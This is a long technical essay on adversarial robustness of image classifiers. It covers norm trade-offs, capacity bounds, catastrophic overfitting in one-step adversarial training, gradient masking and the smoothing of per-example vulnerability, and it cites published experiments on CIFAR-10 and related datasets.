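The total rise in loss along the line stays the same only if the outputs at both ends do. If there are only two classes, a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 at the cat and 0.3 at the dog still gets both right, but its loss rises by just 0.85. Lower confidence therefore flattens the whole line. It doesn't make the model harder to attack, because scaling down all of a model's scores doesn't change its predictions or the distance to the nearest wrong answer. A fair comparison of steepness requires models with the same margin, meaning the same lead for the right answer at the unaltered example.

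### Five features and three ways to measure an attack

With more than one input dimension, the model's slope also has a direction. In a made-up dataset with five features, a positive example has the values $s = (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ and a negative example has the same values with the signs reversed. A linear model computes the score $w \cdot x$ and predicts the class from its sign. If the weights are scaled so that the margin $w \cdot s$ is 1, every such model has the same loss on the unaltered example, $\log(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.31$, and an attacker must move the score by more than 1 to change the prediction.

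The fixed margin is another form of the path argument. The score must fall by 1 between $s$ and the origin, and the weights only determine how much each feature contributes to that fall. If a model with weights $(0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$ stopped using the first feature, the other four weights would have to double to keep the total fall at 1.

The table shows how large a perturbation has to be to bring the score to zero. Each row has the best possible weights for one norm.

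| Weights | Best against | $\ell_\infty$ change needed | $\ell_2$ change needed | $\ell_1$ change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | $\ell_2$ | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | $\ell_1$ | 0.60 | 1.34 | 3 |

With the weights in the top row, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker subtracts 0.67 from every feature and lowers the score by $0.67 \times 1.5 = 1$. An $\ell_1$ attacker does best by changing only the first feature, moving it from 1 to −1. Suppose training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks shifts all the weight to the first feature. Changing the other four features then has no effect, and the necessary $\ell_\infty$ change grows from 0.67 to 1. But the score's slope along the first feature has doubled, so an $\ell_1$ attacker needs a change of only 1 instead of 2. The model is now flatter along four features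 and steeper along one, which makes it more robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks and less robust to $\ell_1$ attacks.

Dual norms explain the pattern. The most that a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change a linear score is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} w \cdot \delta = \epsilon\, \|w\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

and $\ell_q$ is the dual of $\ell_p$. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, what matters against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights. An $\ell_1$ attacker spends everything on the feature with the largest weight, so only that weight matters, which is the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. With a margin of 1, the smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero has size $1/\|w\|_q$. Keeping the sum of the weights small favours relying on the strongest feature, while keeping the largest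 weight small favours spreading the weight out. In a deep network the input gradient takes the place of $w$, as long as the loss is nearly straight over the budget.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, study a noisy version of this example. One strong feature equals the label with a fixed probability, and many weak features each have a mean shifted slightly towards the label. If there are 10,000 weak features, each shifted by 0.02 with noise of standard deviation 1, their sum gives the right label about 98% of the time. Cancelling the average sum takes an $\ell_1$ change of about 200, but an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.04 reverses the shift in every weak feature. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands any $\ell_\infty$ change below 1 but fails at an $\ell_1$ change of 1. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can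 do well against both kinds of attack on such data, and they credit Demontis and colleagues with the earlier result for dual norms in linear classifiers. They also warn that their data is much simpler than real data and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable.

In the five-feature example, every feature carries some signal. Suppose the top model in the table had a sixth feature with no signal and a weight of 1. The necessary changes would drop to 0.40 in $\ell_\infty$, 0.82 in $\ell_2$ and 1 in $\ell_1$. Removing the useless weight improves all three and loses no signal. A network that relies on many such features can become flatter against every kind of attack at once by removing their weights, and a trade-off begins only after those weights are gone.

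### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Nothing so far prevents a model from being steep only halfway between the classes, where steepness does the least harm. A model with too few parameters might not manage it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope between any two inputs: the largest ratio of the change in output to the $\ell_2$ distance. Take $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, random noise in the labels, and a model with $p$ parameters. If the model's training error is below the noise level (the error that a perfect predictor would still make because of the noise), then with high probability

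$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and a factor for how far below the noise level the error is. Fitting the data at all takes roughly $n$ parameters, and fitting it smoothly takes roughly $nd$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. Leaving out the same factors, and with inputs scaled to a length of about 1, the limit is 12 for a model with a million parameters, and it doesn't fall to 1 until the model has about 154 million.

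The proof begins with a single function, chosen before anyone sees the data. In many high-dimensional distributions, a function with a limited slope has almost the same value at almost every input. This property is isoperimetry, and formally it requires that

$$P\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

for every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, where $c$ is a constant of the distribution. Now suppose the labels are random, half of them +1 and half −1. The function cannot equal +1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share, so one of the two values has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance of matching all $n$ labels is then about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model that can represent $N$ different functions gets $N$ chances, so a match becomes likely only when $\log N$ reaches $nd/L^2$. For a model with $p$ parameters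 of limited size, $\log N$ is roughly $p$, and solving for $L$ gives the bound.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The inputs must come from a distribution with isoperimetry, such as a Gaussian, or from a mixture of such distributions. The parameters must have limited size and affect the output smoothly. The labels must contain noise, because without it a smooth function could fit the data perfectly, and no limit would exist.

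Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound is nearly tight. About $nd$ parameters are enough to store every training image with its label and place a smooth bump around each one. If the images are far enough apart, the bumps can be gentle. With fewer parameters, the same construction first projects the images onto fewer dimensions. This brings images with different labels closer together, so low capacity makes the bumps steeper, at least in this construction.

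The limit applies to a small network however it is trained, even if it is trained to imitate a large one. Early stopping might avoid the limit, because it doesn't cover a model whose training error is still above the noise level.

It is much less certain that the bound describes real image data. Bubeck and Sellke applied it to MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and called the exercise "highly speculative". In earlier experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke guessed that the digits vary in only 15 to 150 effective dimensions, which gives a prediction of 1 to 10 million parameters. Rough agreement is easy to get when the guess spans a factor of ten. The theorem also concerns training error and $\ell_2$ distance, while the experiments measured test accuracy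 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, but robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion.

Isoperimetry accounts for the factor $d$. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) assume only that the inputs lie in a bounded region, and they prove a limit of $\sqrt{n/p}$. Under that limit, roughly as many parameters as training examples might be enough. They point out that a model with a million parameters, far fewer than 154 million, can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. They also prove a limit of order $n^{1/d}$ that holds for any number of parameters. It rules out a smooth fit when the number of noisy examples grows faster than exponentially with the dimension, but for CIFAR-10 it is about 1.004 and has no practical effect.

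Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, by contrast keeps the factor $d$ under weaker assumptions. His extensions cover models with several outputs, examples that depend on one another, and inputs that are less tightly concentrated than isoperimetry requires. The last extension applies only to models with fewer than about 16 parameters per training example, so for CIFAR-10 it doesn't cover models large enough that a smooth fit would become possible. Peter also cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) in which random features models stay fragile at any size, so extra parameters may be necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient.

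### No law conserves total curvature

Even where the capacity bound applies, it sets a minimum only for the steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data while its average squared gradient over the inputs is exponentially small. On the flattened line from cat to dog, for example, the average slope is 4.5 if every point counts equally, but zero if only the stretches near the two images count. The bound also doesn't locate the steepest point or imply that flattening one region makes another steeper.

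There is even less reason to think that curvature is conserved. A straight line from cat to dog has no curvature, and lowering a bowl's curvature along one axis doesn't change its curvature along the other. The CURE experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues are a direct counterexample. Their penalty acted on one direction per image, and the estimated sum of squared curvatures over all directions fell. So lower curvature along the directions an attacker is likely to use is not, by itself, a reason to expect higher curvature along other directions at the same image.

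This objection refutes the strong form of the argument, in which a model has a fixed amount of sharpness to distribute. It does not refute the path argument, because there is still a net rise between two points with different labels.

### Real classes may leave enough room

The steepness between classes matters only if an attacker can reach it. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between two images with different labels in each of four datasets. One of these was Restricted ImageNet, which contains some of the ImageNet classes.

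| Dataset | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

In CIFAR-10, a completely flat region as wide as the attack budget could surround each of the two closest images, and a gap of 0.15 would still remain between the regions for the output to change in. SVHN has the smallest gap, 0.03, and only after three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257 are removed.

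Yang and colleagues then prove that a smooth and accurate classifier exists whenever images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Its score for class $i$ is the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by $r$:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } i)}{r}$$

The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. For a picture of a cat, the cat score is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the image by less than $r$ changes each score by less than 1, so "cat" still has the lowest score. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

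This classifier is consistent with the path argument, since its scores still change by at least 2 between classes, but it spreads the change out so that the slope never exceeds $1/r$. The output must change somewhere, but it doesn't follow that the change must make the model easier to attack.

The result doesn't contradict the capacity bound either, because Yang and colleagues assume that classes never overlap, so the image fully determines its label, while Bubeck and Sellke assume noisy labels. Real datasets seem to contain both well-separated classes and label noise. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled, and a model that fits those labels exactly may have to be steep around those examples.

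The existence proof also doesn't give a practical way to build the classifier. The measured distances come from finite samples, but the classifier needs the distance to every image a class could contain, and finding that is about as hard as the original classification task. Yang and colleagues built example networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, but training normally doesn't find such networks. They attribute this to methods that either fail to make the model smooth around the data or produce models that generalise poorly from training images to test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced the gap between training and test performance for two of the robust training methods they tried.

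Other work also attributes the difficulty to learning. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) proved that, even in a simple data model, learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the training algorithm. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that it is hard to learn robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

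*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a toy experiment by Gilmer and colleagues that shows how training can miss an easy solution. The two classes are points on concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3, so a sphere between them would separate the classes perfectly. A network trained on a million points made no errors on 10 million new ones, but its decision boundary was an ellipsoid. Most of the ellipsoid's axes were too short or too long to keep the boundary between the two spheres. The network therefore misclassifies some points on the spheres, in regions so small that random sampling never found them.

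Enough room between classes doesn't remove the trade-off between norms when budgets are large. In the five-feature example, start from the positive example and subtract $\epsilon_\infty$ from every feature. For $\epsilon_\infty$ up to 1, the remaining $\ell_1$ distance to the negative example is $6 - 5\epsilon_\infty$. An attacker who starts at the negative example with an $\ell_1$ budget $\epsilon_1$ of at least that size can reach the same point, and any classifier must then be wrong for one of the two. So no model, whatever its capacity, can withstand both attacks unless

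$$5\epsilon_\infty + \epsilon_1 < 6$$

At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.67, this caps the $\ell_1$ budget at about 2.67, compared with 2 for the linear model in the top row of the table. A more flexible model could improve on the linear model, but only up to that cap. At small budgets such as 0.3 and 0.9, all three linear models withstand both attacks, so there is no trade-off.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

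AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano also disagreed about whether more capacity and data would eventually be enough. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes their 2018 exchange, which began with Yudkowsky's comment on a summary of Christiano's research plans.

Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learns, meaning special inputs that look typical by the training data's standards but get labels people would reject. He did not expect anyone to have a competitive training method that avoids them by the time people try to build human-level AI with machine learning, and he denied that any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

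Christiano guessed in reply that the smallest network that classifies every perturbed image correctly is probably bigger than the smallest one that gets most of them right, and that it needs more data. With a big enough network and enough data, he thought, adversarial training would probably work. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Later results support the first part of Christiano's guess. The capacity bound proves a similar claim, though it concerns slopes and noisy labels, and the 2018 result on sample sizes suggests that more data is needed. The second part, that adversarial training would then succeed, is harder to support. The separation result shows that a suitable function exists, but the concentric spheres experiment shows that ordinary training on a million examples can miss a far simpler one.

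*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) leans towards Christiano's view because of an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They adversarially trained image classifiers with $\ell_2$ budgets of up to 10, then attacked them with perturbations of up to 30. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The perturbations that fooled these classifiers also changed what people reported seeing in images shown for up to 0.8 seconds, while random perturbations of the same size had no effect on people. If people share a robust model's remaining errors, its steep regions are close to where they should be, on the boundaries between categories as people see them.

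That is encouraging evidence about one type of perturbation. A commenter on the essay objected that adversarial training fixes only the weaknesses it trains on and requires a model of what the attacker may do. Another suspected that many real categories have boundaries too intricate for any robust classifier, in which case the separation result wouldn't apply. The experiments also test only small changes to photographs, while Yudkowsky's prediction concerned a powerful search over all inputs. The case for Christiano's view is therefore fairly good for small perturbations of a known type, but the view is mostly untested beyond that.

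### Where the steepness can go

Flattening the loss at some inputs can move the steepness to others. These may lie farther along the path to another class, where larger perturbations can reach them, or close to data points that the training attacks covered badly. Only the path argument implies that some steepness is unavoidable, and that steepness can lie where it does no harm whenever the classes are far enough apart. Whether training puts it there has to be measured.

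The steepness can also move to other types of perturbation. A model that resists many tiny changes may rely on a few strong features, so a large change to one of them raises the loss more. This happens when the model has no unnecessary slope left to remove, or when the perturbation budgets are large compared with the distance between classes.

The third possibility is that the loss could become steeper over the weights, where the path argument does not directly apply. Training pushes a model to give different outputs for a cat and a dog, but nothing similar forces a change along a path between two settings of the weights. The argument for a sharper loss over the weights has to rest on the adversarial loss itself, because the worst perturbation depends on the weights and can change abruptly when they change, as it does in Zhong and colleagues' sparse attacks.

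## Training that flattens the loss at some points and sharpens it at others

Adversarial training flattens the loss only at the inputs its attack reaches. With a one-step attack such as FGSM, each update lowers the loss for an image at a single point on the edge of the perturbation budget. The loss can stay low there but rise between that point and the original image. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called the resulting failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises.

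### How one-step training collapses

Early in training, the loss rises nearly linearly along the straight line from an image to its FGSM point, for example from 0.1 to 2.1. The FGSM point then has the highest loss on the line, and an update that lowers the loss there will usually lower it along the whole line.

But the training loss depends only on the value at $t = 1$, and a curved loss can be low there too:

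$$L(t) = 0.1 + 12\,t(1 - t)$$

The loss at the FGSM point is now 0.1, but halfway along the line it has risen from 1.1 to 3.1, and the slope at the image has grown from 2 to 12. FGSM's full step goes past the peak to a point where the loss is low. PGD takes smaller steps and stops near the peak.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, recorded this change in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Partway through the 71st epoch, accuracy began to fall under seven-step PGD and rise under FGSM. PGD's perturbations became smaller on average, and the squared length of the input gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier level. A hump in the loss close to the image would produce both the smaller perturbations and the larger gradient.

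To see how common such humps were, Kim and colleagues took the images that the network classified correctly both unaltered and at the FGSM point. They tested 100 points along the line for each image and measured the share of images with at least one error. That share rose when PGD accuracy collapsed and fell when the network temporarily recovered. It stayed at zero in networks trained with multi-step attacks. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also found that small perturbations do more damage than large ones after the collapse, and suggests that a new decision boundary forms around the perturbed points.

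The change can be very fast. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a model with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step had been almost as effective as PGD's many steps.

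This training does flatten the loss at one point and steepen it at another. But the path argument doesn't explain why, because the image and its FGSM point have the same label, so the loss doesn't have to rise between them. The steepness is also avoidable, since ten-step PGD training at the same budget didn't collapse and reached 50.5% robust accuracy in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests.

### Why a random start helps, and when it stops helping

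Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training could work if each attack started from a random point in the budget. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. They measured robust accuracy using 50-step PGD with 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
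| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

One-step training took about 12 minutes, and PGD training took 69. Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start works because the training examples then cover the whole range of allowed perturbations. Plain FGSM changes almost every pixel value by exactly $\pm\epsilon$, so the network isn't trained on the values in between.

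Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by altering ten-step PGD training so that it, too, changed every pixel value by exactly $\pm\epsilon$. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for the usual version, so variety wasn't what mattered. They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. For a step of size $\alpha$ from a uniformly random point, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

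$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}$$

At $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 10/255$, this is about 7.1/255. At $\alpha = 16/255$ it is the full 8/255, because a step that long always overshoots the budget and the attack clips it back to the edge. In that case the random start doesn't shorten the perturbation, which fits the 0.0% in the table. A straight line approximates the loss better over shorter distances, so one step comes closer to the worst perturbation.

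If this is right, plain FGSM with a slightly shorter step should do equally well. It did. With a step of 7/255 and no randomness, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start. (They stopped training early in both cases.)

A random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. Longer training can also bring the collapse back at 8/255, as it did in Kim and colleagues' 200-epoch runs.

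Stopping training just before the collapse preserves some robustness but lowers accuracy. In Wong and colleagues' experiments with plain FGSM, early stopping gave 38.9% robust accuracy and reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 85.2% to 71.1%.

### Keeping the gradients aligned

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly if the input gradient is the same everywhere in the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point $x + \eta$ in the budget:

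$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x + \eta)\big)\Big]$$

This quantity, gradient alignment, is 1 when the loss is linear and about 0 when the gradients are at right angles. It fell from 0.95 just before the collapse to 0.05 after it. A newly initialised ResNet-18 started at 0.85, which explains why FGSM training works at first.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also reproduced the collapse in a network with one layer and four filters, where they could see the cause. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise. On an unaltered image its output was mostly negative, so the ReLU activation set it to zero, but a little noise made nearly half of the outputs positive. Only active outputs contribute to the gradient. Suppose 4 of 100 equally weighted outputs are active without noise, 50 are active with it, and 2 are active in both cases. The alignment of the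 two gradients is then $2/\sqrt{4 \times 50} = 0.14$. In the real network, setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds one minus the alignment to the training loss as a penalty. In the curved example above, the slope is 12 at the image and −12 at the FGSM point, so penalizing changes of direction discourages the hump. GradAlign ignores the gradient's length, unlike the curvature penalty CURE, so it does not penalize a steep but straight loss. Training on the usual FGSM loss can reliably reduce that steepness, because on a straight loss the FGSM point has the highest loss within the allowed perturbation.

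GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets of up to 32/255 and, in another test, over 200 epochs. It also prevented collapse in two-step PGD training, which can occur at larger budgets. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes another method that straightens the loss and avoids the gap between the image and the FGSM point.

The drawback is cost, because the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that GradAlign made FGSM training three times slower. Kim and colleagues proposed a cheaper fix, which tests several points along the FGSM direction and trains on the nearest one that fools the network. They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

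| Training method | Unaltered images | FGSM | 50-step PGD | Transferred examples | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random point | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 80.8% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| GradAlign | 83.9% | 44.3% | 31.7% | 83.3% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
| Nearest of three points | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 86.7% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 83.8% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

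These networks trained for 200 epochs, and robust overfitting probably explains why even PGD training scored lower than in shorter runs. Both fixes work, but in this comparison GradAlign took longer than PGD training and gave less robustness. The distance to the tested point has to vary from image to image. When Kim and colleagues used the same perturbation size for every image, set to the average from their method, the network still collapsed.

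Straightening the loss also has limits. Zhong and colleagues found GradAlign ineffective or insufficient against sparse attacks, because the one-step attack changes the wrong pixels. Results also differ on ImageNet, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, training using FGSM with a random start collapsed, while training with plain FGSM did not. They lacked the resources to repeat those runs, so the reversal may be due to chance.

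### Newer explanations and cures

In the table, the collapsed network is more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, at 95.1% against 84.5%, even though the attack is meant to cause errors. This can happen because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, which a network can learn to use.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the collapse as a weak form of backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give a particular answer whenever a trigger pattern appears in the input. They report that collapsed networks respond to universal triggers that distinguish the classes. This is compatible with the hump in the loss, because a network that relies on the trigger at full strength could easily fail at half strength,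 where the perturbation still disturbs the image but the trigger is too faint.

Zhao and colleagues propose repairing a collapsed network by ordinary fine-tuning or by reinitialising some of its weights, and preventing the collapse by penalising unusually large deviations in the weights. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the weights. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast training methods, cites a 2025 remedy that eliminates label information.

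*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes the collapse as a loss of features that several classes share. By its measure, these features almost disappear from the network when robust accuracy drops to zero. This doesn't establish whether losing the features causes the collapse or results from it.

This work is consistent with the earlier diagnosis that the one-step attack stops finding the worst perturbation. The practical gap between one-step and multi-step training has also narrowed. In You and Lee's comparison, N-FGSM, the one-step method with strong noise, came within about three percentage points of ten-step PGD training under AutoAttack.

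### Gradient masking and how to detect it

Catastrophic overfitting is a kind of gradient masking in which the gradient at the image is large but leads a one-step attack past the harmful inputs. In other masked models, the gradient at the image is zero or too small to use.

Suppose the loss is exactly flat within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 from a CIFAR-10 image and rises steeply beyond it. The gradient at the image is zero, so FGSM returns the original image, and so does PGD if it starts there, no matter how many steps it takes. But with a budget of 8/255, a uniformly random starting point lies about 1.0 from the image, outside the flat region, where PGD can follow the gradient to increase the loss.

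Random starts fail if the flat region is wider, with a radius of 1.2 for example, because nearly all of them land where the gradient is zero. The budget may still contain harmful inputs, since its corners are 1.74 away. A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack could find them, because it compares the loss at different inputs and can jump straight to the edge of the budget.

Attackers can also compute perturbations on a different model and try them on the target. This avoids using the target's gradients, but it did not reveal the collapse in the table. PGD and AutoAttack reduced the collapsed network's accuracy to almost zero, yet it classified 80.8% of transferred examples correctly, nearly as many as the PGD-trained network. Kim and colleagues had computed those examples on a network with ordinary training, and all the adversarially trained networks resisted them. Although a successful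 transfer attack exposes masking, a failed one is therefore only weak evidence against it.

Some warning signs take little compute to check. One is higher accuracy under attack than on unaltered images, and another is a small perturbation that succeeds where a larger one in the same direction fails. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the perturbations of a multi-step attack shrink as a network collapses. Even a two-step attack that fooled the network only 16% of the time revealed the change.

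Exact verification gives stronger evidence of robustness than any attack, because it proves that no harmful perturbation exists within the budget. Wong and colleagues applied it to small networks for handwritten digits at a budget of 0.1. They verified 96.8% of digits for a network trained with random-start FGSM and 96.7% for one trained with PGD. Testing the first network with a PGD attack had given a robust accuracy of 97.5%, which was 0.7 percentage points too high. At a budget of 0.3, the calculation was too large to complete even for these small networks, so verification can't replace attacks on bigger ones.

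Masking doesn't show that flattening the loss at the data must raise it nearby, because networks trained with a stronger attack in the experiments above kept most of their measured robustness under AutoAttack.

### Some examples become easier to attack as others become harder

Training can also leave the loss steeper around some images than others. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided the CIFAR-10 training images by the size of their input gradients and trained on each group separately. As the attack's step size increased, catastrophic overfitting occurred first in the groups with large gradients, which is one sign of this unevenness.

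Li and Spratling (2023), in *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing*, give a reason to expect uneven results even without a collapse. If the loss is nearly straight within the budget, the adversarial loss of two training examples adds up to roughly

$$L(x_1) + L(x_2) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla L(x_1)\|_1 + \epsilon\,\|\nabla L(x_2)\|_1$$

Training can lower this sum even if one gradient grows, as long as the rest of the sum shrinks by more. The loss surface then becomes steeper near certain images, while the loss near the rest becomes flatter or lower.

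For example, suppose that both images have a loss of 0.1 and an attack adds 0.5 to each. With only two classes, a prediction changes when the loss passes 0.69, so both images are still classified correctly at 0.6. If training changes the increases to 0.1 and 0.7, the adversarial losses become 0.2 and 0.8. The average adversarial loss falls from 0.6 to 0.5, but the second image is now misclassified, so robust accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

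A weak training attack makes this more likely. If the attack moves a pixel value against the gradient, increasing that component of the gradient lowers the loss under a linear approximation, so training encourages the component to grow.

Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, define an example's adversarial vulnerability as the rise in its loss under attack:

$$\mathrm{AV}(x) = L(x + \delta) - L(x)$$

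They tracked it for every CIFAR-10 training image while a ResNet-18 trained against ten-step PGD. The average for the most vulnerable tenth of images rose during training, while the average for the least vulnerable tenth fell to slightly below zero.

At the most robust point in training, an attack within the budget could still change the model's label for about 20% of the training images, and for about 5% a third of the budget was enough. About half of the images kept their labels at twice the budget, and 14% kept them at any distance along the attack direction, even after a person could no longer recognise the picture. Li and Spratling call this excess "disordered robustness".

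Those last figures apply only to the direction that PGD found for each image, and a much smaller perturbation in another direction might fool the model. A negative vulnerability means that the attack did worse than leaving the image alone, so PGD can't have found the worst perturbation for those images. A gradient-free attack would be a useful check on whether the model is as robust on them as it looks.

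### Smoothing the most vulnerable examples

Li and Spratling tested whether unevenness hurts robustness on new images by fine-tuning an adversarially trained network for ten epochs with an extra penalty. The penalty discouraged any change in the network's raw scores under attack and applied only to the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. The table compares the result with standard adversarial training and with training on additional unlabelled images. Robust accuracy is measured on test images under 50-step PGD, and the other columns describe vulnerability in the training set.

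| Training method | Robust accuracy | Average, most vulnerable tenth | Average, least vulnerable tenth | Share of examples at 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.8% | 1.53 | −0.01 | 12.4% |
| With additional images | 57.7% | 1.38 | −0.01 | 10.0% |
| With penalty on vulnerable tenth | 56.0% | 0.63 | −0.05 | 0.1% |

Robust accuracy also rose with the strength of the penalty, so the extra epochs alone don't explain the gain. But unevenness is only one factor, since additional images improved robust accuracy more while leaving vulnerability almost as uneven.

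The table is also evidence that flattening the loss around some examples doesn't require steepening it around others, although training may still do both when nothing discourages it. The penalty more than halved the average vulnerability of the worst tenth of examples without making the best tenth more vulnerable. However, stronger penalties reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

Li and Spratling's full method, instance-adaptive smoothness enhanced adversarial training (ISEAT), perturbs the weights as well as the image. If $f$ gives the network's raw scores, $v$ is a weight perturbation that raises the adversarial loss, and $m$ is the batch size, then ISEAT minimises the average of

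$$L(w + v;\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i) + \lambda\, c_i\, \big\|f(x_i + \delta_i;\, w + v) - f(x_i;\, w)\big\|^2$$

The factor $c_i$ is 1 for the most vulnerable example in the batch and decreases in equal steps to $1/m$ for the least vulnerable, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. The results below use AutoAttack at 8/255, with a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

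| Dataset | Robust accuracy, standard | Robust accuracy, ISEAT | Unaltered images, standard | Unaltered images, ISEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.4% | 56.5% | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.1% | 28.2% | 56.2% | 53.2% |
| SVHN | 47.5% | 54.0% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 18.2% | 20.6% | 46.4% | 48.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of vulnerability across training images fell from 0.32 to 0.20, and each batch took about 18% longer to process.

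Most of these gains come from smoothing the loss over both inputs and weights, and only a small part comes from concentrating on vulnerable examples. In a separate fine-tuning experiment on CIFAR-10, ISEAT reached 56.5% robust accuracy. Giving every example the same penalty reached 56.2%, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. Smoothing over inputs alone gave 54.5%, and smoothing over weights alone gave 55.3%.

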